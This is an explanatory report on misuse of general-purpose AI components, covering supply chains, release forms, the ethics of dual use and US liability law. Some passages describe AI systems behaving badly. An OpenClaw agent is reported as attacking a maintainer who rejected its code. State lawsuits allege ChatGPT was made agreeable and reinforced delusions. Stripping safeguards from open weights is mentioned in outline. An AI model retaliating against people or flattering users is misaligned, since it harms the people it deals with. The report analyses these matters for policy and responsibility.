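# Assessing the misuse of general-purpose AI components before they are built and released

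## General-purpose AI components and how they come to be misused

A general-purpose AI component is a piece of software, a dataset or a trained model that has many uses and that other people build into their own products. Examples include face-swapping libraries, object detectors (which find and label things in an image) and large language models (which produce text). Companies, universities and hobbyists make such components, and many of them give their work away. A film studio and a blackmailer can install the same face-swapping library, and its maker will probably not hear from either of them.

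Misuse is use of a component by someone who means to do harm, or who knowingly breaks the law or the maker's terms of use. The debate about preventing it concerns both whether makers can foresee misuse at design time and whether anyone should expect them to. Design time is the period before release when makers can still change the component's purpose, data, training and form of release. The two questions are separate, because a maker might foresee a misuse without owing anyone a remedy, and a law might require foresight that no maker has.

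Much of the recent debate concerns general-purpose models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. It also distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Filters that block harmful requests are often part of the system, so someone who obtains only the model gets it without those filters.

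### One detector, several end uses

The object detector is an example of a component that reaches people its maker never meets. You Only Look Once, or YOLO, began as an academic method for recognising objects in real time. Ultralytics, a company that maintains an open-source version, reports 300 million downloads of its software and lists smart cities among the intended uses. The downloads include automated installs, so the number of users is smaller. The software comes with pretrained models, which have already learned from many images and need only a little more training for a new task.

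An integrator does that extra training. Root Nation's *How 19-Year-Old Ukrainian Is Developing Computer Vision System for FPV Drones* profiles one. He spent two weeks preparing images, then gave himself 48 hours to train two versions of a detector for first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The last person in the chain is the operator. According to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons*, pilots flying drones from the firm Odd Systems use a YOLO approach, in which the pilot picks a target and the drone flies the last few hundred metres by itself. Both outlets are minor, but public radio has reported a similar case. Kakissis (2026), in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, described a Ukrainian company that grew rich on pet cameras and now equips drones with AI image recognition.

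The same kind of component can protect people. *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance* (Harvey and LeBrun, 2023) presents a detector for a type of submunition, a bomblet that a cluster weapon scatters.

An object detector returns a box around an object and a label for it. The product built around the detector and the person who runs it determine whether a car then brakes, a clearance team sets out or a weapon closes in on a target. Components like this are dual use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, or both civilian and military ones. The harm depends on the end use, the purpose the item finally serves, which a maker will not find by inspecting only the component.

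### What makers and users can see of each other

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines an organisation as upstream of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The recipient is downstream. The terms are relative, so the drone integrator is downstream of the detector's maker and upstream of the pilot.

The organisations at either end of an AI supply chain have a limited view of each other. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a language model, and a second adapts it (known as fine-tuning) using data from two unrelated hospitals. The app's developer knows its direct suppliers but may know little about what went into their products, and the organisation that trained the model may not know that the app exists.

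The developer also cannot remove an unwanted ingredient. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to a blended soup rather than to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when pulled apart. In their experiments, fairness constraints that an upstream maker had imposed changed the trade-off between performance and fairness for downstream developers, even when they used a different definition of fairness. The experiments concerned bias, not misuse, but they give some reason to think that an early choice stays in the product after others have adapted it.

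*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why the last organisation in a supply chain may be unaware of risks that the law expects it to manage. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, or may not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks appear only when components from different suppliers interact. Suppliers can also lack knowledge of how their components will be used. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes a gap between the general goals for which large companies design pretrained models and the specific purposes for which others deploy them. Researchers have interviewed developers along the chain about who they think should close this gap.

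The number of openly shared models makes the gap hard to close manually. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted about 2.67 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, on 28 February 2026. Most attract almost no notice. Of the 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old and above a minimum size, only 66,909 had two or more likes. Reviewing only the well-liked models would be far more manageable, but a misuser needs just one model, and it could be an unpopular one that the review left out.

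Adaptation multiplies the number of models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found 146 descendants of one IBM language model across five generations. However, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models adapted two or more times account for only 7% of downloads. Most downloads are therefore of original models or models adapted once, so the original maker is less remote from users than the family trees suggest. The figure does not cover products built from the downloaded models.

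Makers could use documents to pass warnings down the chain, but the documents contain less at each step. In a model card, a maker describes a model's uses, limits and risks. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of the models on the site, with a median length of about 238 words, and cards tended to get shorter as models passed from parent to descendant. Licences also changed from restrictive terms towards permissive ones, sometimes departing from the original's terms. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that, over the same years, licences with acceptable-use rules accounted for a growing share of downloads, while the share under licences that allow any use fell. These findings are compatible because makers of popular models increasingly restrict how they are used, while some people who adapt the models drop the restrictions.

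### Misuse, accidents, bias and contested uses

Misuse is only one kind of harm a component can cause. *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023) divides the risks into misuse, unreliability (which includes accidents and discrimination) and systemic risks such as the concentration of economic power. Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same categories, which they call malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

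If the app for doctors' visits invents a symptom and a patient gets the wrong treatment, that is an accident. Nobody intended it, and a better model would make it rarer. Bias is a harm built into the component. If the app transcribes some accents badly, patients with those accents get worse records even when every doctor uses it as the maker intended. Improving a component can make misuse worse. A more accurate detector has fewer accidents, but it also works better for someone who wants to use it to hurt people. A maker whose component passes every test of reliability and fairness can therefore still know nothing about how it could be misused.

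Contested uses that are lawful are harder to classify. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and Owens, 2023) analysed more than 40,000 documents, comprising three decades of computer-vision papers and the patents that drew on them. It found that more than 11,000 surveillance patents drew on such research, and that the number of papers used in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. A patent shows what somebody hoped to build, so these counts are weak evidence of how much surveillance took place. They do show that surveillance was an unsurprising use of the research. Of an institution's vision papers that led to any patents, most led to surveillance patents. Someone who thinks this surveillance is wrong may want to call it misuse, but much of it breaks no law or licence. Maham and Küspert list surveillance as misuse when its motive is political.

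Military use is also hard to fit under the definition, because a soldier who fires on an enemy intends harm but may be acting lawfully. Military use that respects the law of war fits better with the contested uses than with fraud and blackmail. This distinction affects what people can ask of a maker. Foreseeable misuse is misuse that a reasonable maker could expect from known human behaviour and the nature of the product, though statutory definitions vary. A maker can foresee a contested use just as easily, but must then decide whether to take a side.

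### A drug-discovery model run in reverse

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company, uses machine learning to look for new medicines. The organisers of a Swiss government conference series on chemical and biological security asked it for a talk on how someone could misuse such technology. The invitation led to a short article, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, 2022).

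The company's software proposes molecules and scores each one. Normally the score goes up with predicted activity against a disease and down with predicted toxicity. For the talk, the researchers changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity raised the score. In less than six hours on the company's own server, the software generated about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents that were not in the training data. Others were new, and the software predicted that many of these would be more toxic than the known ones.

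The exercise showed that people who already had the software and knew the field could quickly repurpose it to generate molecules predicted to be toxic. It did not produce a weapon or a recipe for one. Urbina and colleagues did not make any of the molecules to test their toxicity, or assess whether anyone could make them. They also ran no comparison with people working without the model, so the article does not measure uplift, which is the gain in success, speed or quality that people get from using a model.

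von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected that the reversal was old news to specialists and the tools had been around for a long time. Predicted toxicity, on this account, covers only a small part of what a weapon maker has to get right, and a state that wants such weapons has no need of new ones. The complaint amounts to saying that the marginal risk was close to nil, marginal risk being the harm that a component adds beyond what misusers could already do with other available means. von Csefalvay concluded that new rules would hinder research and protect nobody.

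That judgement is largely right about the evidence for a new weapons threat, since the article gives no ground for thinking that the software brought an attack closer. But if nearly everyone in the field could see that the score can be used in either direction, makers could have foreseen this misuse without any experiment. Yet Urbina and colleagues, after decades of using computers to improve health, wrote that "the thought had never struck us". They already had the technical knowledge, but it took an outsider's invitation to make them consider the question. One company's account of itself is weak evidence about makers in general. The exercise did change a decision about release, however. Urbina and colleagues said that the company would put restrictions, or an interface under its own control, on any version it offered to outsiders.

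### Decisions that close on release

Before release a maker still has five things to settle: purpose, training data, capabilities, documentation and the form of release.

A component's purpose covers which tasks it should do well, and for whom. A team that wants to count cars can publish a detector for vehicles only, or a general one that users can retrain to detect whatever they like. Training data affects what a model can learn and what others can later train it to do. Bengio and colleagues cite research finding that filtering harmful material out of the data protected against harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

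Makers shape capabilities further during fine-tuning, when they strengthen some skills and train the model to refuse certain requests. They can't fully control the result, because models sometimes acquire abilities nobody predicted. Documentation, including the licence, takes little effort to write and sets out the limits for honest users, but it does little to stop someone who has decided to ignore them.

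How a model is released determines what its maker can still do about a mistake in any of the other decisions. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of release from fully closed to fully open. On this scale, the maker's ability to see and undo misuse depends mostly on whose computers run the model.

| Form of release | What users get | What the maker can see | What the maker can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
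| Fully closed | Nothing | All use, which is internal | Everything |
| Hosted application | A finished product, such as a chat app | Requests and answers, if it keeps records | It can change the model, block a user or withdraw the product |
| Programming interface | Access for their own software | Requests, but little of the product around them | It can change the model or cut off a customer |
| Programming interface with fine-tuning | The same, plus the means to adapt the model | Requests and the customer's training data | It can also withdraw the adapted model |
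| Open weights | The model's parameters, to run anywhere | Download counts, and little else | Nothing in copies that people already hold |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | The materials to study and rebuild the model | The same as for open weights | No copies, though it can pursue known breaches of the licence |
| Fully open | The same materials, free of use restrictions | The same as for open weights | Nothing in copies that people already hold |

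The largest difference in the table is between hosted access, where the maker or its contractor runs the model, and open weights. The weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, so anyone who has them has the model. People who download them can remove the safeguards the maker added to make misuse harder. If the maker later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down. This stops many casual misusers, according to Bengio and colleagues, but determined ones look for a copy elsewhere.

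Running an open model out of its maker's sight also has benefits. A hospital can use one on its own machines without sending patient records to an outside party, and researchers with little money can study and adapt a model they could never have trained. Hosted access offers less assurance than the table suggests, because a maker sees misuse only if it looks, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model outside the maker's control, as with an open model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

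A maker who is unsure can also release in stages, to a small group first and then to larger ones. If the early groups use the model through hosted access, the maker can watch what they do with it and change the component before deciding whether to release the weights, which nobody can recall once they are out.

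## Ethical arguments about a maker's responsibility for misuse

Other people may use a face-swapping library for blackmail even though its maker wrote it for film studios. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, called this moral problem the dual-use dilemma. Researchers who mean only good must still consider how others might use their work when they decide what to do. Miller and Selgelid discuss an Australian team that tried to develop an infectious contraceptive to control plagues of mice. The team accidentally made a mouse virus that killed even vaccinated animals, and the published result raised fears that someone would try the same with a human disease.

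Douglas (2014) argues in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* that a dual-use problem arises only when the risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether a person may go ahead. Most components fall below that threshold. For example, a fraudster could use a library that sorts lists, but nobody doubts that its author may publish it.

A maker's responsibility for misuse can mean a duty to think about it and reduce it before release, or blame for it afterwards. An argument against blaming the maker may still leave the duty in place.

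### Neutral tools and loaded designs

The best-known defence of makers is that tools are neutral and only their uses can be right or wrong. The philosopher Joseph Pitt has argued for this at length, and Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021) reconstructs the argument to reject it. Pitt reasons that if artefacts contained values, people could find them by examining the artefacts, and they cannot. His test case is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Langdon Winner had argued that the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses, and with them the Black New Yorkers who needed buses to reach the beach. Other scholars dispute that history. Pitt objects that a blueprint gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing in the drawing marks either number as a value. He also suspects that people who deny neutrality want to blame machines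 for their own choices.

Boaz Miller replies that people can identify values by asking why a feature is there. Bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from lying down on it. Miller holds that an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, the function requires certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. Heyndels, in *Technology and Neutrality* (2023), thinks Miller's case against Pitt fails but also rejects neutrality. An artefact is something people made for a purpose, and historians and sociologists discover purposes by ordinary research.

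Heyndels reads the neutrality thesis as the claim that no artefact could embody a value, so a single good counterexample, such as the bench, refutes it. But that refutation is little help with general-purpose components. Every feature of an object detector has a reasonable justification unconnected with weapons, so by Miller's rule the detector embodies no bad value. A defender of neutrality can concede that the bench embodies a value and still hold that the detector is neutral.

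A maker has a duty to consider misuse even if the tool itself is value-neutral. Douglas gives the example of a firm that sells household cleaning agents from which others can make illegal drugs. The chemicals are about as neutral as a product can be, yet most people think the firm should consider misuse when it decides what to make and whom to sell to. Boaz Miller argues that the expected bad uses of a neutral product are a weaker reason not to make it than bad values built into it would be, because the maker has to weigh those uses against the good ones. That weighing seems the right way to decide whether to make a component with many good uses.

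Design also affects how easy each use is. Writers on technology call the actions that an object makes possible or easy its affordances. *A Philosophy of Gun Violence* (2022) applies this idea to argue that guns are predisposed to one kind of use. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that a gun makes the person carrying it a potential gunman. Boaz Miller is wary of arguments from experience here, because the rifle he carried for about three years of non-combat military service felt to him like a heavy broomstick. By contrast, Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew he would sooner or later pull the trigger.

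The effort a misuse takes is easier to compare than feelings are. Publishing a method as an app with a single button, rather than as research code, puts it within reach of nearly everyone instead of a few experts. Users can still get around a design, as Pitt points out when he remarks that somebody could have sold buses low enough to fit under low bridges. Makers therefore influence how likely a misuse is, but they don't decide whether it happens.

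### The misuser's free choice

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the most influential account of how a later act can relieve an earlier actor of responsibility. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), their view is that the earlier actor is normally not responsible when a second person exploits the situation by a "free, deliberate and informed" act and the two are not working together. A blackmailer who downloads a face-swapping library meets these conditions exactly. The House of Lords reasoned this way in a case about a drug user who injected himself, and held that the supplier had not caused the injection.

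The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* reports one of Honoré's reasons for limiting how far responsibility for outcomes extends. Without a limit, nobody's successes or failures would be their own, and a student's exam result would belong equally to the parents, the teacher, the doctor and whoever paid the grant. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, says that experimental psychology supports the principles behind Hart and Honoré's account. This evidence concerns how people pick out causes, so critics can accept it and still doubt that blame should follow the same pattern.

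*Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that courts do not apply the formula consistently. If a suspect uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer shoots and kills the hostage, courts hold the suspect responsible, although the officer acted voluntarily and perhaps negligently. The article prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that the connection between the earlier person and the result weakens by degrees. The more predictable the later act, the less it weakens that connection, even if the act was fully voluntary. Feinberg also considers how strongly the earlier person prompted the later act. If a slight prompt was enough, the act is mostly the later person's own.

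For components, these considerations conflict. Sexual fakes are a predictable use of face-swapping software, which keeps its maintainer connected to them. But the maintainer did not push anyone to make them, and the people who do generally wanted to already. The maintainer did supply the means, however, and people who supply a wrongdoer with means may be accomplices. Even people who hold strictly to the intervening-act principle make an exception for accomplices.

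A maker's responsibility for misuse depends a great deal on what the maker knows. A provider who learns that a customer is running a fraud and keeps serving them is knowingly helping with the fraud. A maintainer who knows only that a few of many thousands of downloaders will be blackmailers is more like the owner of a knife shop. If such general knowledge were enough for complicity, almost every seller would be an accomplice.

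General knowledge of a risk can still create a duty of care, particularly for those who profit from the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that employers must answer for wrongs their employees commit at work, even though the employers did not cause the harm. The legal theorist Richard Posner would put responsibility on whoever could have avoided the loss most cheaply. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists four recognised barriers to accountability, including "ownership without liability", in which someone claims the benefits of AI while disclaiming its harms.

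The argument from profit does not apply to a volunteer who gives a library away. Jeremy Waldron has also objected that holding people liable for everything they cause can impose massive losses on someone who was careless for a moment. Both objections carry weight in deciding who should pay, but neither excuses a maker, paid or unpaid, from taking precautions that require very little effort or money.

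### If someone else would have made it

Makers often say that holding back achieves nothing because somebody else would release the same thing. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post about moral choice in general, defends the principle behind this argument, which is to compare what will happen if you act with what will happen if you don't, and to ignore how credit would be shared. If a rival is going to publish an equivalent library next week, a maintainer who refuses to publish prevents at most a week of misuse.

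Douglas doubts that people are so easily replaced. In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in work that made a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. The pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it. A delay of that length may give others time to prepare rules or defences, and small delays can add up because later discoveries build on earlier ones. The example is less encouraging for software, because the owners of millions of public model repositories could not keep an agreement that a few laboratories with rare skills can.

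Even if the claim of replacement is true, a maker may still be responsible for misuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two huntsmen who independently shoot and kill a third person at the same moment. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but each is responsible for the death. A maker is further from the harm than a huntsman, but the case shows that "it would have happened anyway" is not an excuse by itself. Douglas, drawing on Christopher Kutz's work on complicity, argues that scientists may have reason not to join a group that wrongfully enables misuse, even if their own part makes no noticeable difference. Many people think the same way about their carbon footprint. This argument assumes that the group is doing wrong, which may not be true of people who maintain face-swapping tools with reasonable care.

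The claim that someone else would build the component anyway therefore bears on how much difference a maker makes. It can be decisive for someone who judges actions only by their results, but not for someone who thinks that taking part can be wrong in itself. Both should ask for evidence about who the other maker is, when the rival version would appear and in what form. A rival might publish a year later, or offer hosted access instead of open weights.

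If an equivalent component is freely available, honest users also lose little when one maker adds restrictions. Unless misusers are more willing to switch than honest users, a maker can't easily argue both that restrictions are useless because everyone can use a substitute and that they deprive honest users of something important.

### Honest users and the duty to look

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, use the term "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" for the danger that a restriction reduces use more than misuse. In one of their examples, an image generator refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Miller and Selgelid start by presuming that research is permissible, because knowledge and freedom of inquiry are good in themselves. Honest users have the strongest complaint when they already depend on a component and have no alternative. A maker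 less clearly wrongs people by withholding something they never had.

Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on AI capabilities are warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted intervention is available. Miller and Selgelid recommend an approach they call "designing-in ethics", which means looking for another option before trading one good against another. For example, a researcher might publish a finding but give the details needed to repeat the experiment only to people with security clearance. The extra security may then cost money but leave freedom mostly intact. Miller and Selgelid admit that such an option does not always exist.

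A maker who never considers misuse will not find these options. "Scientific isolationism" is Douglas's name for the view that scientists may decide what to pursue without morally appraising its likely uses. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, said that when people see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about it afterwards. One defence of isolationism is that early predictions are unreliable, and Miller and Selgelid themselves doubt that anyone could have foreseen the mouse virus. But uncertain evidence can still help in judging risk, which is higher when there is a clear route from a result to a weapon that some group is known to want.

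Douglas finds the idea of a division of moral labour more promising. A lawyer serves the client and relies on the legal system to make verdicts generally just. Scientists might likewise leave misuse to regulators, who can combine security and ethical expertise and assess whole fields at once. But Douglas argues that this works only if regulators do their share, and in 2014 most research funders and ethics committees did not consider misuse. Even under an ideal division, scientists could make society safer with little effort by making a cursory check wherever there was a clear and severe risk.

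Even this modest duty requires makers to take a brief look every time, because they cannot otherwise tell whether a risk is clear and severe. Occasionally it requires a longer look. Heyndels adds that ignorance can be culpable, especially in people who create new technology for many users.

### Three makers compared

In the arguments so far, responsibility depends on five factors: how foreseeable the misuse is, how much the component contributes to it, whether the maker can prevent it, how burdensome prevention would be, and whether substitutes are available. The table applies these factors to typical cases. An optimisation method is a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and it works for almost any model.

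| Factor | Author of a general optimisation method | Maintainer of a face-swapping library | Provider of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Knows only that some people who train models will do harm | Can name the likely misuses but not the misusers | Can name the likely misuses and identify some misusers |
| Size of contribution | Slight, and the same for every use | Large, since the software does the central step | Large for some misuses, and renewed with every request |
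| Ability to prevent | Can withhold the method, but has no control after publication | Can choose features and defaults, but cannot recall copies | Can refuse requests, block users and change the model |
| Cost of prevention | Very high, since every honest user loses the method too | Low for leaving out some features, high for withdrawing the library | Staff time, mistaken refusals and less privacy |
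| Substitutes | Other methods, perhaps slower | Often other free libraries | Open models for many tasks, fewer for the hardest |

The developer of the optimisation method owes little more than the brief look. Anderljung and Hazell expect limits on access to algorithmic insights to be blunt, though sometimes warranted. Here, the only available limit would affect everyone who trains models.

The maintainer bears more responsibility, mostly for the details of the design. Under Boaz Miller's rule, the library as a whole is acceptable, but a feature whose only reasonable purpose is to pass off fakes as genuine would not be. Maintainers sometimes say that they cannot control what people do with their code. This is true once people have copies, which is a reason to take more care before release.

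The provider of a hosted model has the heaviest responsibility of the three, because it can act on what it learns. Once it knows from its records that a customer is committing fraud, the comparison with a knife shop no longer holds. This doesn't mean the provider must read everything. Surveillance harms honest customers, and the provider has to consider that harm when deciding how to prevent misuse.

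### Many hands

Few AI products have a single maker. Suppose a criminal uses a voice-cloning app to impersonate people's relatives and ask for money. One group collected the recordings, another trained the model on them, somebody fine-tuned it, a company hosts it and a small developer built the app. Each can blame the others. This is the problem of many hands, in which responsibility is spread over so many contributors that nobody seems to have much of it.

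Each person's responsibility for a harm depends on what they knew, what they did and what they could have prevented. One person's responsibility therefore does not reduce another's, though some may be more responsible than others. Neither huntsman is only half responsible for the death, and neither becomes less guilty when he learns that the other fired too. Similarly, adding a sixth contributor to the five would not in itself make the others less responsible. The problem looks worse if people imagine blame as a fixed amount to share out, because every new contributor would then reduce everyone else's portion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law often takes a similar view, and in most legal contexts someone can be responsible for the whole of a harm by being only one of its causes.

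Compensation can be divided, because the victim needs the money only once. The work of prevention can also be divided. The group that trained the voice model might leave customer checks to the company that hosts it, which is better placed to make them. But Douglas's condition applies here too, so the arrangement excuses the group only if the company actually makes the checks.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements make it impossible to hold anyone accountable. They used 15 publications and interviews with 27 AI professionals to draw up a list of 20 conditions that make accountability unachievable, and judged that 17 were present in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its proposed code, and the person who ran the agent could not be identified. Accountability in this sense requires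 someone who can explain their conduct and face consequences, but moral responsibility does not, so whoever ran the agent may be to blame even if nobody ever finds them.

Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that people invent AI supply chains and could design them differently. A maintainer can provide an address for reports of misuse, and a hosting company can keep a record of who runs each agent. Makers who could easily do such things and choose not to are partly responsible for the gap in accountability and for any misuse they could have prevented.

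## What the law expects of the makers of components and models

A maker can be morally responsible for a misuse without being legally liable to the victim. In the United States, a victim who sues a maker usually has to show that the product was defective or that the maker meant to help the wrongdoer. The European Union also imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs, and some of them explicitly mention foreseeable misuse. California and New York have begun to impose similar duties on makers of the most capable models.

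### Defective products and sound parts

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm that their defective products cause. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarized American case law in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1997), which is binding only where courts adopt it. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Those risks can include misuse, such as standing on a chair. Courts are much more reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable when a criminal uses a product that works as designed. They have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

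Makers of parts have a further defence, the component parts doctrine. In 1996 McArthur Davis lost three fingers and half a thumb on a line of metal presses at a microwave-oven factory in Memphis. Komatsu had made the presses and fitted each with a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when anything breaks it. Another company had designed the layout to the factory's specifications, with a robot in the path of the last light curtain, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. A federal appeals court asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether state law protected a component maker in such a case. In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee court held that it did and adopted the doctrine as set out in section 5 of the Restatement.

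Under section 5, the seller of a component is liable for harm from the finished product if the component is itself defective and the defect causes the harm. The seller is also liable if it "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. Designing a part specially for the product can count as substantial participation, as can playing a large role in choosing which part to use. Building to a buyer's specifications does not count, and neither does technical advice alone. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* gives juries in that state essentially the same test.

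Drawing on earlier cases, the Tennessee Supreme Court reasoned that without the rule, suppliers would have to hire experts to check machines they had no part in designing. In one of those cases, a foundry's plan for installing a furnace left an open pit, and a worker fell into it. The furnace maker knew about the dangerous installation plan but was not liable, because the furnace was sound and the foundry had created the pit.

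The publisher of a general object detector is in a position similar to the furnace maker's. A company that sends engineers to fit its model into a customer's product is closer to substantial participation. However, the doctrine grew out of industrial accidents and defective products, and most misuse involves neither. When a blackmailer uses a face-swapping library to make a convincing fake, the library has worked as designed, so the victim's claim may fail for lack of a defect before a court considers who integrated the library.

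### Helping someone else break the law

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that another person commits. American copyright law has the most developed rules on secondary liability for technology with many uses. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), copyright owners sued over the Betamax, a home video recorder that people could use to copy films illegally or to record a programme to watch later. The Supreme Court held that selling it was lawful because it was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held that makers of file-sharing software could be liable, even though the software had lawful uses, because they had promoted it as a tool for infringement.

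Neither case settled whether a company is liable when it keeps serving customers it knows are breaking the law. The Court took up that question in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a tracking firm working for the music companies sent it 163,148 notices of infringement on its subscribers' connections. The music companies pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

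On 25 March 2026 all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to infringement. Knowing about the infringement and failing to act is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the rule too narrow. She objected that a provider could now safely sell a connection to a customer who admits that a rival provider cut him off for years of piracy.

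Sotomayor would have applied the general law of aiding and abetting, which is not limited to copyright infringement. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), plaintiffs argued that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by hosting and recommending the Islamic State's posts. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the companies had given those posts no special treatment and had not consciously taken part in the attack to help it succeed. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Court accepted that gun manufacturers knew that some unlawful sales took place, but Mexico had not identified specific criminal transactions that the manufacturers had aided. Sotomayor noted that courts can sometimes infer intent from specific knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot a person with it may be liable even without wanting anyone shot.

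The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that the *Cox* decision will make it harder to hold AI companies liable for infringement by their users. That prediction covers only claims based on users' infringement. Unlike an internet provider, a hosted model produces the text or image itself, so a copyright owner can still argue that the AI company is the infringer.

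These cases protect the maintainer of a face-swapping library who knows only that some downloaders will be blackmailers. They would give less protection to someone who advertised the library as a way to make sexual fakes of classmates. It is uncertain whether they protect a hosted provider that knows a particular customer is running a fraud, because *Cox* is a copyright decision and specific knowledge can count as evidence of intent under the law of aiding and abetting. On the moral arguments, though, continuing to serve that customer is clearly wrong.

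A maker concerned only with avoiding secondary liability has little reason to look for misuse, because the law requires it to prevent very little and looking can only add to the knowledge that could make it liable.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Public authorities can also use consumer protection law, which lets them accuse a company of misleading its customers without proving that it meant to help a criminal. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence, including mass shootings.

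Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states also accuse the company of failing to disclose known risks. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to impose civil penalties and damages. Some also want limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, that many other AI products lack. It said no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

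Only some of these allegations concern misuse, such as planning a shooting with a chatbot's help. A user whose delusions the chatbot reinforces is not misusing it. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) connects the suits to an $18 billion settlement that Meta agreed to over children's safety. The suits show that the choice of legal theory changes what a model maker can be held liable for. If the claims succeed, a maker's public statements about safety could expose it to more liability than its users' crimes do. An anonymous maintainer who promises nothing would face little risk under this theory.

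### American rules that apply before harm

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. The definition excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form, so the law uses a version of marginal risk.

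Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar publication duties and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws deal with disclosure and very large harms, and neither applies to a face-swapping library or an ordinary object detector.

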